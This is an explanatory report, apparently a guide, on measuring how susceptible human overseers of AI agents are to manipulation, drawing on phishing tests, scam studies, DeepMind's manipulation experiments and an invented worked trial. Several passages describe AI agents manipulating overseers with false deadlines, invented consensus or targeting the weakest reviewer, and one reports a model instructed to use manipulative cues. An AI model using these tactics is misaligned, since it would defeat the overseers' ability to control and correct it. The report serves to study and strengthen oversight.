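A simulated attempt reproduces a whole deception, from first contact until the person complies, refuses or reports it. The best-known kind is the phishing test an employer sends its staff.

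For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues posed as a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force". In late 2021 they contacted 644 people, with an average age of 86, from a long-running study of ageing at Rush University in Chicago. Their letters, emails and phone calls warned of unusual activity on the person's file, and a live agent on the phone asked for details to confirm it.

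| Response by phone | People | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call back | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke without scepticism or gave personal information | 106 | 16.4% |

The headline figure of 16.4% depends both on how many people spoke to the agent and on how many of those were taken in. Of the 203 who spoke to it, 52% were taken in. Overseers have to read the requests they receive, so the rate among people who engaged is the relevant one for them, though 52% is not an estimate of their own rate. The agent avoided the high-pressure tactics that real fraudsters use, so the participants' risk from real fraud may be higher.

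The experiment also exposed a weakness of questionnaires about past fraud. Participants who were taken in were no more likely than the others to have reported earlier fraud, but they scored lower on a scam awareness questionnaire. This supports asking people what they know about scams rather than whether they have been defrauded.

Simulated attempts are good at measuring whether people report something odd and how quickly. A seeded case in a queue may not show this if the overseer can reject it and move on. But a simulated attempt usually has no neutral version for comparison. If 20% of overseers approve a request that contains a false deadline, the organisation can't tell how many would have approved it without the deadline. More realistic attempts also take much more time to prepare, since they can require live callers, working websites and convincing documents.

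### Rating the difficulty of a test

A phishing test's results depend on which email the employer sends. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* summarises a study at UC San Diego Health in which 1.8% of recipients failed when the email concerned an Outlook password and 30.8% failed when it concerned vacation policy. An employer that sent the password email in January and the vacation email in June might conclude that its staff had become 17 times as likely to fall for phishing.

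The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates this difficulty. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, explain how to apply it in three steps:

1. Count the visible cues, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link or a generic greeting. The guide lists 23 kinds, and each instance counts. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many". Fewer cues make an email harder to detect.
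2. Score how well the story fits the recipients. Four elements get an even number from 0 to 8: whether it mimics a workplace process, whether it is relevant to their jobs, whether it matches current events, and whether ignoring it seems risky. A fifth score, for relevant training or warnings, is subtracted from the total. A result of 10 or less is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.
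3. Look up the combination. An email with few cues and a medium or strong fit is very difficult to detect, while one with many cues and a weak fit is among the easiest.

For example, a false notice about a late payment might score 8, 8, 4 and 6 with a finance team. If the team has had some relevant training, subtracting 4 gives 22, a strong fit. With six visible cues, the email would rate as very difficult to detect. The same email might fit a team of engineers so badly that it rated as only moderately difficult. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) uses the scale because a standard rating makes results from different organisations easier to compare.

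The scale would need changes for oversight. It treats urgency as a cue that could give an email away, though urgency may also make some people comply. Many of its other cues, such as missing logos, have no counterpart in an agent's request. Its idea of fit transfers better, since a bad request that resembles earlier good ones is presumably harder to catch.

Past results can also provide a difficulty rating. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each threat picture as the share of its appearances that screeners missed. Each picture appeared 376 times on average. An organisation could do the same on a smaller scale by trying its cases on people who won't take the real test. Difficulty can vary widely even between tasks of the same general kind. In the coding study, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another.

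### Randomised trials of presentation

In a randomised trial of presentation, overseers judge the same cases, but each case is randomly assigned neutral or manipulative wording. Suppose an agent requests access to a payroll system that it doesn't need. Half of the overseers see a plain request, and the others see the same request with a claim that three colleagues have already agreed. The access, the available records and the time limit are identical, so a reliable difference in approvals must come from the claim. Anthropic's coin-flip trial also relied on chance, but it measured influence rather than susceptibility.

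This design takes the most work per answer. Researchers have to write matched versions of every case, confirm that they differ only as intended, and recruit enough overseers to distinguish a real difference from chance. The design also tests only the tactics its designers thought of, whereas a real system might adapt its approach to the person.

The test setting can also mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Participants also know that they are being watched. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, this knowledge leads people to change how much evidence they require, to avoid mistakes. If participants are equally careful with both wordings, the difference in error rates may still be informative, even though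 the rates themselves are too low. But the extra care could help most against manipulation, in which case the trial would understate susceptibility.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* shows what a large randomised experiment can establish and what it can miss. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

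Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then fell by chance into one of three groups:

- One group talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Another talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. It also had orders not to deceive people or invent information.
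- The third group did not talk to an AI and read cards with one-sided arguments.

Everyone then gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. The table shows the share of participants with each result, calculated from the study's counts. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed over.

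| Domain and outcome | AI told to use cues | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: switched view | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money for a donation | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched view | 65% | 62% | 35% |
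| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched view | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so an organisation shouldn't assume a result from one office applies to another.

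#### Propensity and efficacy

The study measured propensity by having another language model look for eight cues in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other people or institutions, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

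The cue rate more than tripled, but the two versions of the model did not differ reliably on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, they differed reliably on only three of 12 outcomes: strengthened views in finance, and both strengthened and switched views in health. The version instructed to manipulate had the larger effect on all three, so the instructions did sometimes matter.

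People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. The cues were not randomly assigned, so these associations don't show cause and effect. For example, the model may have used fear and guilt when somebody was already resisting.

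Counting cues therefore does not measure harm. A developer who reduced an agent's cue rate from 30.3% to 8.8% could report a large improvement while overseers approved almost as many bad requests as before. A model can also influence people with a selective account of the facts that contains none of the eight cues. Propensity is still worth tracking, because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is objectionable even if it fails, and because developers can measure it before any overseer works with the system.

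Efficacy did not measure harm either. People may have changed their minds because of good arguments, and neither cho.could be marked as a mistake because the options had no right answer. The study also compared the AI with one-sided cards rather than an honest AI adviser, so some of the AI's advantage may come from conversation itself. To test its overseers, an organisation needs cases where approval is clearly wrong.

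The cue counts are uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set. Experts and ordinary raters also disagreed about what counted as a cue. Conversations with simulated participants produced much higher rates, 64.5% with instructions and 22.3% without. An organisation that tests an agent only on simulated overseers may therefore overestimate how often the agent would manipulate real ones.

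#### No chance to check

Participants in the policy studies could not leave the browser window, because the researchers did not want them to discover that the charities they might donate to were fictitious. The funds and supplements in the other studies were fictitious too, so participants had no outside record to consult. The studies therefore can't show how much verification protects people. An overseer who can open a test server might resist a claim that would persuade someone with only the conversation, but might also never open the server.

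A trial for overseers could test this directly by randomising both the wording of each request and whether the overseer can open an independent record. The organisation would then learn whether access to the record reduces the effect of manipulation, and how often overseers open it without a reminder.

King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind has released the materials for running such studies and plans to examine agentic capabilities next. That work would be closer to oversight, since participants so far have discussed a choice with a chatbot rather than deciding whether to approve its actions.

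### Ethical limits

Overseers should give general consent to covert testing before it starts. They need to know that some requests will be tests, what the organisation will record and who will see the results, but not which requests are tests or when they will arrive. Yu and colleagues sought no extra consent for their mock scam because it depended on deception, although an ethics board approved it and participants had already joined the wider study. An employer has less reason to skip consent, because it can ask everyone when they take the job. General consent may make overseers more careful, but this distorts the results little if the testing is permanent.

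Debriefing should follow the test quickly. Google DeepMind ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to confirm that participants had understood. The pandemic interrupted the Rush University debriefing, which was still under way when the paper appeared in September 2023, nearly two years after the calls. A similar delay could be dangerous in oversight, because someone who believes a false claim from a test may use it in a real decision. The approval software should reveal that a case was seeded as soon as the overseer has decided it, and correct any false claims in it.

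Failing a test should not lead to punishment. Under European Union rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score on projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Retraining is reasonable, and a temporary move to other work may be too, if the overseer's pay stays the same. But if bonuses or jobs depend on the score, overseers have a reason to hunt for test cases, warn each other or reject anything unusual. Small samples would also make punishment unfair. Of 100 overseers who each catch 88% of seeded cases in the long run, about 11 would miss three or more in a test of ten through bad luck.

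Nobody should test manipulation on overseers while they hold real authority. An employee who clicks a link in a phishing test does no harm, but an overseer pressured by a false emergency might widen a real permission or rush through the genuine requests next in the queue, even if the test request itself is blocked. Test cases hidden in live work should therefore be plainly worded. Manipulative versions should be run in a separate copy of the approval system, while participants' decisions have no effect and a colleague covers their real queue. The manipulative wording should come from a fixed set that people have reviewed, because an AI system improvising its own might use something more upsetting than anyone had agreed to.

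### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Design | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Do overseers know the common tactics and where to check a claim? | Questionnaire | Correct answers, including on genuine requests |
| How many bad requests get through on an ordinary day? | Plain seeded cases in live work | Misses and wrongly questioned requests, by difficulty |
| Would anyone report a suspicious approach, and would the report reach someone who can act? | Simulated attempt in a separate system | Reports, time to the first report, and the attempt's difficulty |
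| How much does manipulation add to overseers' mistakes? | Randomised trial of wording | Wrong approvals under each wording |
| Does an independent record protect overseers from manipulation? | Randomised trial of wording and access to the record | Wrong approvals, and how often people open the record |
| Has a new version of the agent become more manipulative? | Cue counts from test conversations, which test the agent rather than its overseers | Cue rates, with people checking borderline examples |

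An organisation that can run only one test should usually choose plain seeded cases. If overseers miss half of the bad requests when nobody is manipulating them, the organisation has a problem to fix before it needs a randomised trial of persuasive wording. If they miss very few, the trial becomes more valuable, because good results on plain requests don't show how overseers would perform under pressure.

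## A worked susceptibility study

The following study is invented, and its figures only show how to plan and analyse a randomised trial of wording. A company wants to know whether false urgency makes its overseers approve bad requests from AI agents. Sixteen overseers agree to take part, using a separate copy of the approval system.

The company prepares 40 requests, half of them sound and half flawed. The flawed ones should be rejected, for instance because the bank account differs from the one in the supplier's file. For each request, overseers can open a record that settles whether it should be rejected.

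Each request comes in two versions, an urgent one with a false deadline and a neutral one with a true but unimportant sentence of about the same length, so length can't explain a difference in how overseers judge them. Overseers have the same time limit for both. Every overseer judges each request once and sees ten flawed and ten sound requests in each version. Half of the overseers see the urgent version of a given request and half see the neutral one, so the urgent requests are no harder overall.

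A sound request with a false deadline still counts as sound, because the action itself should go ahead. Overseers who doubt the deadline can flag it with a separate button, and the company doesn't count these reports as mistakes.

The software shuffles the order of the requests for each overseer, because people's judgements drift during a long task. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, had 80 students compare 200 pairs of photographs, as passport officers do. They caught 74% of the mismatches in the first 40 pairs and 53% in the last 40. If all the urgent requests came at the end, a similar drift would look like an effect of urgency.

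The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, applied it to phishing, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to human oversight of AI. In the first phishing experiment, 152 people checked 40 emails for a fictional office worker. They judged whether each email was phishing and chose what to do with it. Performance differed between the two tasks, so overseers in the invented study make the same decision they make at work, to approve or reject.

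### How many judgements to collect

The company first decides what difference would matter. It expects overseers to wrongly approve about 20% of flawed requests in neutral wording, and it would change its procedures if urgency raised that to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for the number of judgements needed in each condition:

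n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 reflects the 5% risk and 0.84 the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4, so the company needs about 79 judgements on flawed requests in each wording. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 82. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 30%, would take 291 judgements in each wording.

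The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but a lenient overseer tends to be lenient every time. Suppose the correlation between one overseer's judgements is 0.1, which is a plausible guess because *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.2. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgements per overseer and r is the correlation. With ten judgements each, the multiplier is 1.9 and the requirement rises to about 150 judgements. Fifteen overseers would be enough, but sixteen can be split evenly, giving 160 judgements. If the correlation were 0.2, the company would need about 221.

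This correction is cautious when every overseer sees both wordings. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that correlation within groups reduces statistical power when each group receives only one treatment, but increases it when each group receives both equally. An overseer's general leniency then affects both conditions and cancels out. The multiplier would be about 0.9, and 71 judgements would be enough. But this calculation assumes that urgency affects every overseer equally. The company has no reason to believe that, so it keeps the larger sample.

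### Separating ability from readiness to approve

The analysis starts with the share of flawed requests that overseers reject (the hit rate, H) and the share of sound requests that they reject (the false-alarm rate, F).

Signal detection theory assumes that every request arouses some degree of suspicion, and that flawed requests arouse more on average. The overseer rejects a request when suspicion passes a threshold. Two formulas turn H and F into a measure of ability and a measure of where the threshold lies:

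d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 10% becomes −1.282. Sensitivity, d', is how far apart flawed and sound requests look to the overseer, and is 0 when they look the same. Bias, c, is 0 when the overseer is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, and positive when the overseer leans towards approval.

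The invented results are as follows.

| Wording | Flawed requests rejected (H) | Sound requests rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 128 of 160 (80%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Urgent | 96 of 160 (60%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 1.90 | 0.70 |

For neutral wording, d' is 0.842 + 1.282 = 2.12, and c is −(0.842 − 1.282) / 2 = 0.22. Overseers approved 20% of the flawed requests with neutral wording and 40% of those with urgent wording, so their susceptibility to false urgency is 20 percentage points.

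Most of that drop comes from overseers' greater readiness to approve. If bias had risen to 0.70 while sensitivity stayed at 2.12, overseers would have rejected about 64% of the flawed requests, so the change in bias alone accounts for about 16 of the 20 points. The drop in false alarms also supports this, because overseers who had only become worse at telling good requests from bad would have rejected more of the sound ones.

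Percent correct would hide this. It falls from 85% to 77.5% in the study, but in a queue where one request in 100 is flawed, the same rates would raise it from about 90% to 95%, because most requests are sound and hurried overseers approve more of those. The company would see percent correct improve even though overseers were approving twice as many flawed requests.

The estimates of d' and c are less certain than two decimal places suggest. With the same allowance for correlation, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in bias runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so a shift towards approval is fairly well established. For sensitivity, the interval runs from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 0.9, so the study can't rule out a serious loss of ability, though its best estimate is a small loss. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much for flawed requests as for sound ones. *Signal Detection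 Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* (2018) examined that assumption for phishing because it was unclear whether the assumption was safe.

Scores for individual overseers are even less reliable. An overseer with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 60% chance of making no false alarms in ten sound requests, which gives no finite score because z(0) is infinite. A standard correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends a statistical model that analyses all the judgements together and allows for differences between people and between items. This model needs no such correction and reduces the risk that a few unusual requests produce the result.

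### Why the remedies differ

The same 20-point rise in wrong approvals could have come from only a change in bias or only a loss of ability. The last column of this table shows how many sound requests overseers would reject if the company made them cautious enough to catch 80% of flawed urgent requests again.

| Cause of the 20-point rise | d' under urgency | Sound requests rejected under urgency | Sound requests rejected after restoring H to 80% |
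|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to approve alone | 2.12 | 3% | 10% |
| The invented result | 1.90 | 5% | 15% |
| Lost ability alone | 0.95 | 24% | 46% |

If the main problem is that overseers approve too readily, encouraging caution works and has modest drawbacks. The company can stop rewarding quick approvals, remind overseers of the consequences of a wrong approval, or impose a waiting period. In the 2016 phishing study, people who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, although that correlation doesn't prove that reminders work.

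If overseers have lost the ability to tell the requests apart, more caution would make them reject nearly half of the sound ones. Such overseers need more time or better information, such as a screen that shows the supplier's recorded bank account beside the requested one.

Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, used a simulation to compare the two approaches for phishing. Reducing people's bias towards trusting emails brought a greater net benefit than improving their ability to recognise phishing. This result may not hold for overseers, because their mistakes have different consequences.

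The right amount of caution depends on those costs and on how common flawed requests are, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are flawed, a wrong approval costs £10,000 and a wrong rejection costs £50. At the study's error rates, mistakes on 1,000 requests would cost about £25,000 with neutral wording and £42,500 with urgent wording. If a wrong approval cost only £500, the totals would be about £6,000 and £4,500, so the urgent wording would save money by making approval more likely. The company should therefore encourage caution on high-stakes requests rather than on all requests.

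Real experiments have found changes in both bias and ability. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes, but their sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ reliably from those of people without AI. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. In the face-matching study, by contrast, people had lower sensitivity when they had two or four seconds per pair than when they had ten. Urgent wording might also reduce overseers' sensitivity if it made them spend less time on each request.

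Presentation can also make an overseer too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested five AI models as overseers of another AI's recommendations. When the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of the checks supposedly behind them, the models still caught errors at least 99% of the time. But the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two most advanced models barely changed. A company that uses AI overseers should test each model separately and count both missed errors and wrong rejections.

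### Sixty cases without a failure

Suppose another team places 60 plainly worded flawed requests in its overseers' ordinary work, and the overseers reject every one. Their true rate of wrong approvals could still be close to 5%. If it were exactly 5%, the chance of rejecting all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which is just low enough to rule that rate out at the usual 5% significance level.

Drug safety researchers use the rule of three for this. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if an event never occurs in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. For 60 cases, that is 5%. The team would need 300 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%. At a 5% rate, ten of every 200 flawed requests received in a year would get through.

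The limit is higher if the cases are not independent. Sixty cases split among six overseers, with the correlation assumed earlier, give about as much information as 32 independent ones. The upper limit is then between 9% and 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly a study that found no harmful events looked for them. The equivalent question for overseers is how difficult the cases were.

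### The weakest overseer

A team of overseers can be easier to manipulate than its average member. If ten overseers each have an independent 5% chance of yielding to a manipulative request, the chance that all ten resist is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A system that could send the request to each of them in turn would therefore have about a 40% chance of getting at least one to yield. Asking the same overseer ten times would give the same chance if each attempt were independent.

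Real overseers differ, which helps a system that can choose whom to ask. Suppose nine of the ten have a 1% chance of yielding and the tenth has a 41% chance. The average is still 5%, but a system that had learned whom to approach would have a 41% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. In Canfield and Fischhoff's simulation, the most vulnerable users similarly accounted for a large share of the phishing risk.

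Overseers may also share a weakness, such as a mistaken belief about which deadlines are real. Their decisions would then be correlated. The chance that at least one yields would be below 40%, but if one did yield, the others would be more likely to yield too.

The company should therefore look at the spread of results as well as the average. Ten urgent flawed requests per person are too few to show who is weakest, but retesting the lowest scorers on new requests would show whether they were unlucky. The company can also reduce the risk without identifying anyone by assigning requests at random and showing any earlier refusal to the next overseer.

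### Reporting the result

A fair statement of the invented result might read:

Sixteen overseers each judged 40 requests, half of them flawed, in a separate test system. They wrongly approved 20% of flawed requests in neutral wording and 40% of those with a false deadline. The difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 34) measures their susceptibility to this tactic. They wrongly rejected 10% of sound requests in neutral wording and 5% of those with a false deadline, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 2.12 for neutral wording and 1.90 with a false deadline, and bias toward approval was 0.22 and 0.70 respectively. Greater readiness to approve probably explains most of the effect, but the results are also consistent with a substantial loss of ability to tell flawed requests from sound ones.

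This result would not show that overseers approve 40% of flawed urgent requests in their ordinary work. Half of the test requests were flawed, far more than in a normal queue, and the overseers knew they were in a study. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* reports the same two limitations in its phishing experiment.

A high score would also not show that an overseer is safe at work. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the phishing test to 98 people whose home computers already ran monitoring software. Their scores were unrelated to whether the computers had encountered malicious software, files or web addresses. A later analysis, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, found that people whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files. Malicious files can arrive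 in other ways, so data from home computers are only a rough measure of phishing risk, but these results give no reason to think that test scores predict safety outside the test.

The company should also avoid three broader claims:

- That its overseers resist manipulation in general. The study tested one tactic, and a false claim that colleagues had already approved might work better or worse.
- That its AI agents manipulate people. The company wrote the false deadlines itself, so the study provides no evidence of how often the agents would invent them.
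- That urgency has no effect on a team whose result is not statistically significant. A study of this size could easily miss a 10-point rise in wrong approvals, which would still let through half as many flawed requests again.

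## Training, second approvals and other general protections

A waiting period can help protect overseers from false deadlines, but an AI system might next try an invented agreement or a one-sided argument. General protections such as training, second approvals, lighter workloads, AI assistance and easy reporting of mistakes should help whatever the tactic. Training is probably the most familiar of these, but large trials of it have had disappointing results.

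### Training

Most of the evidence comes from phishing tests in which anyone who falls for the email sees a short lesson. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of such tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page.

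The lessons lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Some emails were so convincing that the lessons made almost no difference. A false notice about holiday policy fooled 31% of the employees who got no lessons and between 30% and 32% of those in the other groups. Employees who had just taken the mandatory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year before.

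Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive lesson, which asked questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than those who abandoned one. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson, although those who finished a page of plain text had no such advantage.

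Two trials by researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, suggest that reminders matter more than lessons. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees who received eight test emails over 15 months. Half saw a voluntary lesson whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half made 2,730 dangerous mistakes, while the other half made 2,155. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the lesson page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have thought the company had stopped a real attack.

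In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues then tested 4,554 employees with three emails over six weeks. The table covers people who entered their details at least once.

| What happened after a failure | Failed twice | Failed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| A warning email, without an immediate lesson | 14.0% | 1.5% |

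The warning email worked about as well as the lesson. It threatened compulsory training after a second failure and was copied to the employee's manager, so fear may have helped as much as the reminder did. Giving the lesson the next day worked as well as giving it immediately. Offering chocolates for reporting test emails had no clear benefit, and neither did compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice.

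Lessons may even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university staff. It estimated that clicking and then seeing a lesson made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next test email. The increase was larger when the two emails used similar cues, but lessons that urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed it. These estimates are less certain than a trial's because they depend on statistical adjustments for differences between people who click and people who don't.

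A course is therefore likely to reduce wrong approvals only slightly, and not for long. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which improvements in security quiz scores had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after a month. A two-minute reminder every few weeks would take less time than a long annual course and might well achieve as much.

### Specific warnings and general advice

Experiments on fraud education have been more encouraging. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, randomly assigned American adults to a short video, a short text or no lesson. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, participants then said how willing they would be to invest in various offers, some fraudulent and some legitimate. The lessons made them less willing to invest in the fraudulent ones. FINRA, which regulates American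 brokers, reports no evidence that the lessons put people off the legitimate ones.

The benefit faded without a reminder. Half of those who had received a lesson got it again after three months, and only that half still showed an effect three months after that. The experiment measured what people said they would do with their money, so the effect on real losses could be smaller.

General awareness of fraud seems to protect people less. In the FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Fraud?* (2026), 15% of people who kept themselves informed about fraud had lost money, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Some had probably started reading about fraud because they had lost money. By contrast, in the 2019 survey of people who had reported scams, those who already knew about the particular scam were far less likely to have lost money.

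Neither survey can show cause and effect, but the San Diego trial compared the two approaches directly. Some employees saw general advice, and others saw a lesson about the exact email they had just clicked on. Neither group did consistently better afterwards. However, the next email usually used a different pretext, so the trial couldn't show whether a specific lesson helps against the same scheme. Taken together, the evidence most likely means that a specific warning works better than general advice against the scheme it describes, but has little advantage against others.

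The best results came from warnings attached to the suspicious message. In the first Zurich trial, a third of the employees saw a short notice on each test email saying it looked suspicious, and another third saw a notice that also gave reasons. The short notice cut dangerous mistakes from 2,994 to 998. Adding reasons lowered the number to 893, which was not a reliable improvement.

Those notices appeared only on test emails, so they were never wrong. A real system would also flag some good requests, and overseers might learn to ignore it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad, and the software flags 90% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. Overseers would see about 55 false alarms for every correct alarm. If the software flagged only 0.1% of good requests, they would see about one false alarm per correct one. A simple comparison, such as whether a bank account matches the supplier's file,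 is more likely to be that accurate than a general judgement that a message sounds manipulative.

### Second approvals

A second overseer helps only by catching bad requests that the first one approves. Suppose each of two overseers wrongly approves 20% of bad requests, and an action needs both approvals. If their errors are independent, the pair approves 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad requests. If they always make the same mistakes, the pair approves 20%, the same as one overseer alone.

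Two overseers' errors often overlap because they rely on the same information. Suppose both read the same AI-written summary, which leaves out the problem in 15% of bad requests, so both approve those. In the other 85%, each independently misses the problem 6% of the time. One overseer would approve about 20% of bad requests, and the pair would still approve about 15%. Adding a third or even a tenth reader would barely change that. If the second overseer instead worked from the original records and made independent errors 20% of the time, the pair would approve about 4%.

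Consulting the same AI agent separately can have a similar effect, because it may lean the same way each time, as the agent in Anthropic's trial usually did.

A second approval may also make each person less careful. If each relies on the other and their individual error rates rise from 20% to 45%, the pair will approve about 20% of bad requests, the same share as one person did before, even if their errors are independent. Pairing people up did not help them find rare targets in the visual search experiments.

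Second approvals take extra time and block more good requests. If each overseer wrongly rejects 10% of good requests, two overseers judging independently will block 19%. Organisations should therefore reserve second approvals for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. The second overseer should decide before learning the first one's decision, and should not benefit from the approval.

Second approval should also require both overseers to agree. If each overseer independently approves 20% of bad requests, requiring both approvals lets through 4% of them, while allowing an agent to take a refused request to the other overseer lets through 36%.

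Planting known bad requests can show how much two overseers' errors overlap. If both review the same 100 bad requests and each misses 20, they would both miss about four of the same requests if their errors were independent. If they both miss 16 of the same requests, the second overseer catches only a fifth of what the first one misses.

### Workload and role

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They did not test these measures or suggest a maximum number of approvals per hour.

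An organisation can use its own results to limit how many requests an overseer approves in an hour. It could pool seeded cases from many overseers and compare how often people miss problems after 5, 10 or 20 approvals. If misses rise after 10, the limit should be about 10, and further requests should wait. Difficult requests need a lower limit than easy ones.

The software can also check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean attention is fading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well on what is measured. For example, an overseer who knows the software times each review could leave a request open while doing something else.

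Rotating overseers gives them a rest and limits how long one agent can build a relationship with any one of them. Moving them between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task also keeps their skills in practice. However, newcomers know less about what is normal. A protected record of past decisions makes it harder to mislead them about what was approved.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all the changes together. This interrupts the overseer less often and shows how the changes fit together. But it could also hide one dangerous change among 50 harmless ones, so the approval screen should list changes to permissions, payments and monitoring separately.

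Overseers' experience supports giving them less to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities and a chance to exchange views with colleagues. Overseers can do that safely once each has recorded a decision, but discussing a request beforehand could lead them to make the same error.

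Mitchell and colleagues also propose that overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. An overseer handling a refund could look at the order, write down the amount owed, and only then open the agent's proposal. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

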